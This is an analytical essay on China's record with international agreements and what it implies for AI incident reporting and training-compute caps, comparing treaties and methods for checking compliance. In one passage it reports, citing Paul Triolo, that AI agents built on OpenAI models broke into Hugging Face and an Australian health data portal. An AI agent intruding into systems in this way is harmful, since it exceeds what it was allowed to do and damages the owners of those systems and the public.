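China did worse with COVID-19. The fullest official review is *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021) by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO set up at its members' request. The panel found that doctors in Wuhan quickly noticed the unusual pneumonia in December 2019. On 30 December the city's health commission sent hospitals urgent notices, which leaked. The WHO learned of the outbreak from public sources the next day, asked China for information on 1 January and received a reply on 3 January. The WHO did not declare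 an international emergency until 30 January, though the panel thought the outbreak probably met the criteria by 22 January.

The panel criticised the whole system for being slow but did not accuse China of breaking the regulations. One of its 13 members was Zhong Nanshan, the Chinese doctor who had announced on 20 January 2020 that the virus was spreading between people. The panel called February 2020 a lost month because most other governments could have acted but waited to see what would happen.

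China says it informed the WHO and other countries promptly, and regularly from 3 January. That is hard to accept in full under the notification rules, because officials in Wuhan knew by 30 December of a cluster of severe pneumonia with no known cause, which was plainly unusual and arguably serious. Government laboratories had the virus's genetic sequence by about 3 January, but it became public only on 11 January, when a Shanghai scientist's team released it without official approval. Police in Wuhan also reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues.

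Delays of even a few days mattered because infections were doubling roughly every week, according to early estimates. At that rate, infections would have grown about eightfold in the three weeks between the first public notice and the announcement that people were infecting one another.

Local officials were probably afraid to send bad news upwards, and Wuhan's mayor later said that he needed permission to disclose it. That would fit the weak administration that Chayes and Chayes describe. But national health authorities also restricted what laboratories could publish, so local officials were not solely responsible for the delay. A company or ministry required to report serious AI incidents would face the same pressures, and there might be no patients to reveal what had happened.

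China let an international team visit Wuhan in early 2021, a year after the outbreak, but withheld some of the raw patient data the team wanted. That July it rejected the WHO's plan for a second round of research, which would have included laboratory audits. By then other governments had accused China of causing the pandemic, and Chinese officials called the plan political.

The panel recommended letting the WHO investigate in any country at short notice and publish its findings without the government's approval. When governments amended the regulations in 2024, they added a new level of alert for pandemics but no right for the WHO to enter a country. The United States rejected even these amendments in July 2025, and it left the WHO in January 2026.

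## What China has promised on AI so far

China has signed no binding agreement that limits how it builds or uses advanced AI. It has joined non-binding summit declarations and reached understandings with American presidents, and some Chinese companies have made their own pledges. None of these commitments is checked by inspectors, and many require so little that it is hard to say what would violate them.

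### Summit declarations

In November 2023, China, the United States, 26 other countries and the EU issued the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intentionally or not. They promised to study the risks together but accepted no limits or deadlines, so a signatory could hardly violate the declaration. China's signature is still evidence that its government was willing to acknowledge publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe.

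Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister who represented China, also told the summit that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI. Two weeks earlier, Xi had claimed the same right in his Global AI Governance Initiative, which added that AI must always remain under human control.

The table shows how China and the United States responded to seven declarations, none of them binding.

| Declaration | Subject | China | United States |
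|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | military AI | endorsed | endorsed |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | military AI | did not endorse | wrote it |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | risks of advanced AI | signed | signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | AI safety | did not sign | signed |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | military AI | did not endorse | endorsed |
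| Paris statement, February 2025 | inclusive and sustainable AI | signed | did not sign |
| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | military AI | did not endorse | did not endorse |

China accepted three of the seven AI agreements. Three of the four it refused concerned military AI. The United States accepted five, including one it had written, and refused the other two under President Trump.

China's position on autonomous weapons is less demanding than it sounds. In 2018 it said at UN talks that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defined these weapons by five features, including that nobody can stop them once they have started. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so the ban would be what Downs and colleagues call shallow.

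### Geneva and Lima

Chinese and American officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American participants say they came to discuss AI's dangers and that the Chinese side turned to export controls on chips. China's account also records its objections to American restrictions. That account shows very limited consensus and no agreement, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter that translated it.

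China's choice of officials suggests that it treated its AI talks with the United States as part of the wider relationship. The foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese delegation. By contrast, the ministry's arms control department co-chaired a similar dialogue with Britain a year later, according to the ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the American talks mainly as a way to steady the relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

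A Chinese statement in August 2024 pointed to a second round of the US-China intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* noted at the time, but the round never took place. China does not seem to have been responsible. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

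In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi reached their understanding on human control of nuclear weapons. They signed no joint text, but each government included the point in its own account of the meeting, so neither can easily deny it. Before the 2026 dialogue began, Asia Society called the understanding the only concrete one on AI between the two countries.

The Lima understanding covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could still interpret early-warning data and recommend a strike, leaving an officer a few minutes to agree. Outsiders could not tell how much of the decision the officer had made.

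### Company pledges and a proposed organisation

Some companies have made promises that are much easier to check. In May 2024, 16 AI developers, including the Chinese company Zhipu, promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Each framework would state the level at which the company considered a risk intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later.

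By the end of 2025, 12 companies had published such frameworks, and none of them was Chinese. Some signatories in other countries had also failed to publish. Anyone could check this without an inspector, because the frameworks were supposed to be public. But the companies had made the promise, and the Chinese government had not committed to enforcing it.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, made a separate pledge through a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to test their models for dangers, employ safety teams and be more open about risks. Outsiders can reliably check only the last promise, and the results are mixed, since only half of the leading companies have recently reported safety evaluations.

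In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese experience and products with developing countries. The proposal is mainly about access to AI and common rules. It would not limit AI training or create a right of inspection, so China would gain influence from it without giving up much.

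### The September 2026 agreement

Talks with Washington restarted slowly under Trump. In May 2026 he and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would discuss AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the meetings could begin within four to eight weeks and would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Quartz reported in July that the two sides still had not settled who would attend or what they would discuss, and that China wanted technical rather than political talks. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

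Xi visited Washington later that month, and each government published its own list of what the leaders had agreed to. The table compares the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
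|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | the two countries "established" it | they "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | to exchange views on risks and benefits | the same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel for warnings | agreed, for "SI incidents" | agreed, for "AI incidents" |
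| Terminology | the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | not mentioned |

The two texts differ little, apart from Trump's preferred name for the technology. More importantly, neither defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or explains what happens if a government stays silent. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was not clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

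### Whether the dialogue and the channel work

By late November 2026, neither government had reported a second session of the dialogue. The two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and The Korea Times had taken the promised "next exchange" to mean that meeting. Whether the governments kept their promise depends on whether that conversation counts as the exchange.

The channel does not seem to be ready. On 10 November, Bessent still described it as something the governments were setting up, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Neither government has announced using it, but they may have had nothing to report or may have kept a warning secret.

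The technology consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that before the channel can work, both governments need rules requiring their own AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Agents built on OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and an Australian government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

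The victims of such an attack would know that something had happened. If American investigators traced it to a Chinese AI system and Beijing had sent no warning, they would have evidence of a breach. They would probably have no evidence of an accident that stayed inside a Chinese laboratory. The WHO's rules on outbreaks have the same weakness, but they set criteria and deadlines that outsiders can compare with a government's behaviour. The AI channel has neither, so China could stay silent about a serious accident and argue that it did not have to be reported.

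China has also refused to talk during past crises. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing AI dialogue with regular meetings and a narrow scope. They base this partly on the two countries' military talks on safety at sea, but China cancelled those talks too after Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, and they did not resume until 2024.

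### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to address the safety risks of AI and always keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese account contains no promise about military AI.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had made such a promise, but his description of it changed during the interview, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched" without a human. Many warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. If AI controlled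 such a gun, the first version of the promise would forbid it from firing without human involvement, while the last would allow it.

VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement. China could deny having promised anything if it later let AI launch an operation, and outsiders would struggle to prove that no officer had approved the operation.

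A broad promise could still require China to give up something it wants. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. The military would lose some of that speed if a person had to approve each decision.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but did not say what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

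### Concern or advantage

Xi has called for human control of AI since 2023, and he also warns about the technology at home. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, a group of the Communist Party's most senior leaders, that AI brings unprecedented risks, and called for systems to detect dangers early and respond to emergencies. These remarks are better evidence of concern than a speech to foreigners, because officials take them as instructions. The party also has its own reasons to fear software that nobody can control, since it tightly restricts what its citizens read.

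However, Beijing has rejected calls to slow AI development, and NDTV reports that China has dismissed American warnings about AI as "fear marketing". Chinese officials evidently do not think that keeping AI under human control requires building it more slowly. Their position also makes it less likely that Beijing talks about risk mainly to hold back American companies. If that were the aim, it should have welcomed calls for a slowdown, which would have restrained the leading companies most.

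There is stronger evidence that China wants technology and standing from these talks. According to Minh Phương (2026), in *Trung Quốc*, Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi asked the United States on 13 November 2026 for wider cooperation on science, technology and AI, and objected to defining security too broadly. Chinese officials often make that objection to American export controls. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". Talks between only the two countries also confirm China's position as the other great AI power.

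China could both want better chips and fear what AI might do. Its motives would be clearer if the United States proposed a demanding safety rule without easing the chip controls. China did agree to the incident channel without any easing of those controls, but so far the channel requires almost nothing.

The United States has not publicly offered China any limit on training or releasing advanced models. In September Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American technology to China while the United States was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. At the summit in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

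Cui Fan, an economist at a Beijing university, concluded that the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). McGuire, who doubts that China would keep an AI treaty, thinks the September summit's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship can support, VOA reports.

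## Which precedents carry over to limits on AI

China's AI promises so far require too little to show how it would respond to strict limits, so people debating such limits usually reason from older agreements. They reach different conclusions partly because each chooses cases that resemble AI in some ways and ignores how those cases differ from it.

### Arguments from the record

McGuire argues mainly from nuclear arms control. He reports that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and he expects Beijing to see any limit on its AI the same way. He estimates that China is eight months behind the United States and argues that it will not accept a serious limit while it thinks it can catch up. He therefore wants Washington to tighten export controls until the American lead reaches 18 or 24 months. He thinks China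 would then have reason to sign a treaty that limited American AI even modestly, and would comply for fear that better American models would expose any cheating.

China's record partly supports McGuire's case for pressure. American sanctions helped to reduce China's weapons exports, and the threat of trade restrictions helped to bring it into the Montreal Protocol. But in both cases other governments combined pressure with rewards, and McGuire offers few. The nuclear record is harder to reconcile with his argument. China refused three-way talks when the United States had 13 warheads for each Chinese one, and it agreed to a dialogue only after that ratio had halved. Two points in time are too few to prove that the smaller gap caused the change, but they give no support to the idea that China bargains more readily when it is weaker.

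McGuire also thinks Chinese leaders lack the fear that the Cuban Missile Crisis gave Washington and Moscow, which signed two agreements within nine months of it. China had its own nuclear crisis with the Soviet Union in 1969, but its agreements with Moscow on border troops and missile launches came decades later, when relations were much better. Fear of nuclear war may therefore not be enough to produce an agreement.

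Dodge and Hochberg agree that China is behind but conclude that it wants AI arms control, because limits would slow the leader while China cheated. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. But if being behind made China eager for limits, it should have welcomed nuclear talks that might have constrained the United States, and it did not. The contrast between the legal systems is more plausible for secret conduct than for published rules, which China has usually changed after losing WTO cases. American law also did not stop the US government from using forbidden anti-dumping methods for years.

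Dodge and Hochberg add that nobody can inspect or cap computing time, trained models, talent or electricity. (They disclose that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, largely wrote the section containing this argument.) Yet they want to deny China advanced chips, which requires governments to know who makes the chips and where they go. A treaty would require the same tracking, and it would be harder to police than an embargo because inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing.

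The R Street Institute, in *AI Dialogue with China*, advises the United States to talk to China but not to sign any agreement. It fears that China would leave a treaty once the other countries had adapted to its limits, as Japan left the naval treaties in the 1930s, or stay in and cheat secretly, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Neither example involves China, which has not left any of the 17 treaties compared earlier, while the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. The biological weapons example is more relevant, because American officials believe that China also broke that ban. But the ban has no inspectors, so the example shows the danger of that kind of treaty and is little evidence about treaties with inspectors.

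R Street also objects that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage". It considers the number of parameters, the internal values a model learns in training, and rightly finds this a poor guide to ability. Training compute is a better candidate, though still imperfect. Tonnage was imperfect too, since two ships of equal weight could differ greatly in fighting power. The larger problem with compute is that better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given ability.

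A different worry is that Beijing might sign in good faith and then fail to control its own local governments and laboratories. *A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI, relies on national regulators that are independent of politicians. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party, and local officials may protect an AI company that brings them investment and prestige. The CFC-11 case supports this worry. Advanced AI involves far fewer companies than insulating foam, which should make it easier to supervise. But HFC-23 emissions rose even though the gas comes from only a few known plants.

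Those who favour a treaty use precedents more cautiously than their critics suggest. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, cites nuclear treaties and the Montreal Protocol to show that governments have made similar agreements before, but says this does not mean an AI treaty would be easy. One difference is that private companies build AI, while governments own nuclear weapons. He also compares the market for CFCs, about $10 billion when governments negotiated the Protocol, with Nvidia's value of $4 trillion. That ratio of 400 exaggerates the difference, since a company's value reflects many years of expected profits, but AI is still worth far more to China than CFCs were.

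Scher sees one difference that favours an AI treaty, which is that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, while an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill its owner too. This would reduce the temptation to cheat only if Chinese leaders believed it. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) offers evidence that they might, including Xi's call that year to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". But Beijing has rejected calls to slow down.

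### Six features compared

The table rates the main precedents and two possible AI agreements on features that could affect China's behaviour. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Agreement | Stakes for China | Substitutes | Remote detection | Payment or trade penalties | China's position | Who would cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear limits (refused) | very high | none | good for silos, poor for warheads | none | far behind | the state |
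| Nuclear test moratorium | high | computer models, in part | good for large tests, poor for small ones | none | behind in test data | the state |
| Chemical weapons ban | modest | other weapons | poor | trade limits on non-members | no clear gap | the state |
| Missile export promises | modest | other exports | poor | sanctions, nuclear trade | outside the suppliers' club | state firms, later private ones |
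| WTO rulings | economic, one industry at a time | often | rarely needed, as most rules are public | tariffs | latecomer | ministries, local governments |
| CFC-11 ban | low | yes, slightly dearer | good near downwind stations | both | latecomer | small firms |
| Outbreak reporting | moderate | none | poor until the disease spreads | none | no clear gap | local officials, then Beijing |
| AI incident notice | low to moderate | not applicable | good if victims are abroad, poor inside a laboratory | none so far | behind | companies, then the state |
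| AI compute cap | very high | existing models, better algorithms | good for large data centers, poor for small clusters | chip sales could serve as both | behind | companies and the state |

The features affect different decisions, so counting matches across a row would be misleading. China's position and the stakes matter most to whether it joins. Its compliance then depends more on whether others can detect a breach and whether the likely violators are officials or private firms. Substitutes and payments affect both decisions by making the sacrifice smaller.

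No precedent matches a compute cap in every respect. The nuclear limits come closest on stakes and on China's position, but private companies could not break them. The CFC-11 ban involved private companies, but they made a cheap product that nobody needed for national security. A negotiator would need the nuclear case to prepare for a hostile government and the CFC-11 case to prepare for violations by companies.

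### An equivalent of air sampling

Air sampling exposed the illicit CFC-11 because the gas drifted abroad and stayed in the air, even when the factory was hidden. A training run leaves no comparable trace. Its product is a file, and although it uses electricity and gives off heat, so does permitted work in a data center.

The nearest equivalent would be a count of the world's AI chips. Governments would subtract the chips they could locate from the total that factories had made, and the remainder would be the chips available for secret work. The count is feasible because so few companies are involved. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

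The current count of advanced AI chips is incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. It could place only 15 percent of the total in specific buildings, though it looked only for large ones.

Even a better count would miss many chips. An error of 1 percent would be about 200,000 chips. Scientists measured the rise in CFC-11 emissions to within about 5,000 tonnes a year, when the air held 5.6 million tonnes of the gas. An equally precise chip count, relative to the total, would be off by about 18,000 chips, enough for 18 secret clusters of 1,000 chips that could each break the MIRI cap in under two weeks. Air sampling would also have missed a factory that released only a few tonnes of CFC-11,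 but so little gas would hardly have harmed the ozone layer.

The count would be more useful if governments tracked every new chip from the factory, because they would then have to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began. Most of the factories are outside China, so other governments could do much of the tracking without Beijing's consent. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power this year as American firms. As Chinese factories improve, outsiders will lose this advantage. Tighter export controls might also make the count harder by driving Chinese buyers to smugglers, whose sales do not appear in company records. But well-enforced controls would leave fewer chips to find.

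Published models could also hint at a violation. If a Chinese company released a model far better than the cap should allow, other governments would want an explanation. But the company might have found a better algorithm while staying under the cap, and an army would have no reason to publish its model.

### What each method of checking would find

Satellites can find large data centers mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this method reliable above about 10 megawatts, the power needed for roughly 10,000 H100s, and possibly unreliable below that. A cluster of 1,000 H100s uses about as much electricity as 1,000 homes, so it could fit into an ordinary industrial building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images only as a supplement to other checks.

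Inspectors could start by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Future chips could report their location by answering signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show roughly how far away each chip was. But each chip would have to sign its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would need physical access at first, because owners could defeat remote checks by not updating the chips' software.

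Inspectors would also have to show that the chips were not doing forbidden work. In one approach, called compute accounting, a data center records every job. Inspectors repeat parts of some jobs on computers that both governments trust, and the owner shows that too few unexplained hours remain for a forbidden run. By MIRI's figures, one H100 would take about 280,000 hours to reach the cap. A center with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for about 61 percent of them. The share would rise to 96 percent at a center with 10,000 chips and 99.6 percent at one with 100,000. The largest data centers, which satellites find most easily, would therefore need the most exact accounts.

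Scher and Thiergart describe a cruder method, in which groups of 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, but they could not be used efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would not have to read any code.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use external devices that would intercept the data passing between chips or measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, national intelligence and interviews with staff. Governments could start on these three soon, but a determined state could probably evade the technical layers until engineers have done much more research. Baker and colleagues designed the system for work that occupies thousands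 of chips for several months. 5,000 chips running for two months would do about 26 times as much computation as the MIRI cap allows, so these methods suit a cap much higher than MIRI's.

| Method | What it could find | Access it needs | How China has treated similar access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | large undeclared data centers | none | cannot prevent it |
| Tracking new chips | chips that never reach a declared site | chip factories, mostly outside China for now | admits inspectors to commercial chemical plants |
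| Inspectors and cameras | missing or extra chips at declared sites | entry to data centers | admits inspectors to declared sites, but refused WHO laboratory audits |
| Compute accounting | forbidden runs at declared sites | job records, some code and data | no close precedent |
| Devices in or beside chips | forbidden work, moved chips | changes to the hardware | no close precedent |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | secret projects anywhere | staff who can speak safely | police reprimanded a doctor who warned of COVID-19 |

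China says little about its nuclear weapons, but it has accepted inspections, mostly at civilian sites it had declared, such as chemical plants. A commercial data center resembles those sites, while a military one is more like the sites that China keeps closed. Whistleblowers could reveal violations that other methods miss, but they are probably less dependable in China than in a country where employees can go to a newspaper or a court.

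Intrusive inspections have become rare everywhere. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. On the centre's index of how thorough a treaty's checks are, START I scores 58.7 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.8. The centre finds that politics explains exceptions such as the Biological Weapons Convention better than the danger of the weapons does. The three highest scores belong to START I, New START and the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, all between Washington and Moscow. None is still in force, and China was never a party to any of them.

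A government can also stop cooperating later, as Russia did when it ended New START inspections in 2023, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could count such a refusal as a violation in itself. Inspectors would then not need to prove what happened at sites they could not enter.

China might have honest reasons to refuse inspectors access. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that records of chip use could reveal how fast a country can expand its computing power and which data centers serve its military. If governments withhold data for that reason, other countries become less certain about compliance and ask for more access, which increases the fear of spying. Daley wants the inspected country to be able to check exactly what inspectors collect and keep. It is not yet clear that anyone can build a system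 for this that would withstand a hostile government.

### First case: a duty to report incidents

If China and the United States turned their planned channel into a binding duty to report serious AI accidents, the strongest precedent would be outbreak reporting. Both require someone inside an organisation to admit a failure to superiors, who must then admit it to foreigners. China understated SARS but promptly reported a new bird flu in 2013. In the first weeks of COVID-19, its officials were slow and secretive. Reporting of AI accidents would therefore probably be uneven, with the longest delays when an accident embarrasses a powerful company or local government.

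China's missile-launch notices show that it will warn rivals when silence could be dangerous, but they are a weaker precedent because a government plans its launches and can prepare the notices in advance. The suspension of drug and nuclear talks over Taiwan matters more, since China might also stop answering an AI channel in the kind of crisis when the two governments need it. China's refusals to accept nuclear limits are almost irrelevant to a reporting duty, which would not limit what it could build.

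Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks with AI, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A government would not report its own attack, so a duty to report AI incidents could cover only accidents. Outsiders could notice if a government failed to report an accident that did damage abroad, but probably not if the accident happened inside a laboratory.

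An AI agreement could make a government's failure to report easier to judge by copying the criteria, deadlines and duty to answer questions in the outbreak rules. Companies would have to report directly to national authorities, because local officials might hold back bad news. China built a direct reporting system for hospitals after SARS, but it did not prevent the delays in Wuhan.

The two governments have made a modest start. Bessent said on 10 November that they also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Shared tests could help them agree on which failures are serious. Triolo told VOA that whether the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information, since an honest account of an accident could reveal how a company trains its models.

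### Second case: a cap on training compute

China's refusals to accept nuclear arms limits are the strongest evidence about whether it would accept a cap on AI training, because it would again be negotiating while behind in a technology that its military wants. A cap like MIRI's would at least set the same maximum for China and the United States, and the 1997 border agreement shows that China can accept equal troop ceilings with mutual inspections. But China had little wish to exceed those troop ceilings, and it would very much want to train better models.

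The Montreal Protocol provides some evidence that a better offer could persuade China to join a treaty it would otherwise refuse. China joined after other governments created a fund, which then paid in instalments as factories closed. For a compute cap, the obvious incentive would be chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how buyers used its chips, it could sell more of them instead of banning sales to whole countries. Washington might release a batch each time inspectors confirmed that the previous one was in a declared data center. McGuire would call this a gamble. Unlike with cash, a government that broke the treaty could train forbidden models with the chips it had already received.

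If China joined an AI treaty, its moratorium on nuclear tests would be the best guide to how the state would behave. China has apparently carried out no large test since 1996, knowing that others would detect one, but outsiders cannot determine whether it carried out a small one in 2020. By analogy, China would probably not run a forbidden AI project in a huge new data center. The evidence gives much less confidence that it would not run one on a cluster of 1,000 chips in a military building.

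The CFC-11 case is a better guide to how private companies would behave, and the evidence it provides is moderately strong. It suggests that some companies would break the cap if inspections were rare, and that the Chinese government would act once outsiders produced convincing measurements. But China responded slowly to many American complaints about missile exporters, so it might do less when the offender was useful to the state. The number of possible offenders also depends on how low the cap is, since only a few companies can afford 10,000 advanced chips but thousands could afford 16.

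A higher cap would therefore be easier to police. The table extends MIRI's figures to show how long a secret cluster would take to exceed caps of different sizes.

| Cap on a single training run | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (the MIRI draft) | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 4 months | 12 days |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | more than 3 years | 4 months |

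With a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a cluster small enough to escape detection by satellite would have to run for at least four months to exceed it, giving informants and intelligence agencies more time to find it. Daley points out that discovering a forbidden run after somebody has copied the finished model is informative but too late to serve as a warning. MIRI would object that the higher cap permits models trained with 100 times as much compute, which may already be dangerous, and that better algorithms would make them more capable every year.

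Governments faced a similar choice in 1963, when they were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, but neither number was based on seismology alone. They settled for a treaty that did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to check.

Daley considers a weaker bargain for AI, in which each country would declare its large training runs in advance but could still carry them out. China's binding agreement to warn Russia of missile launches is a fair precedent for this. Such a bargain would appeal most to a country that expected its rival to catch up anyway. A government that expected a short lead to become permanent would lose by giving notice, and at present the US government is more likely to be in that position than China's.
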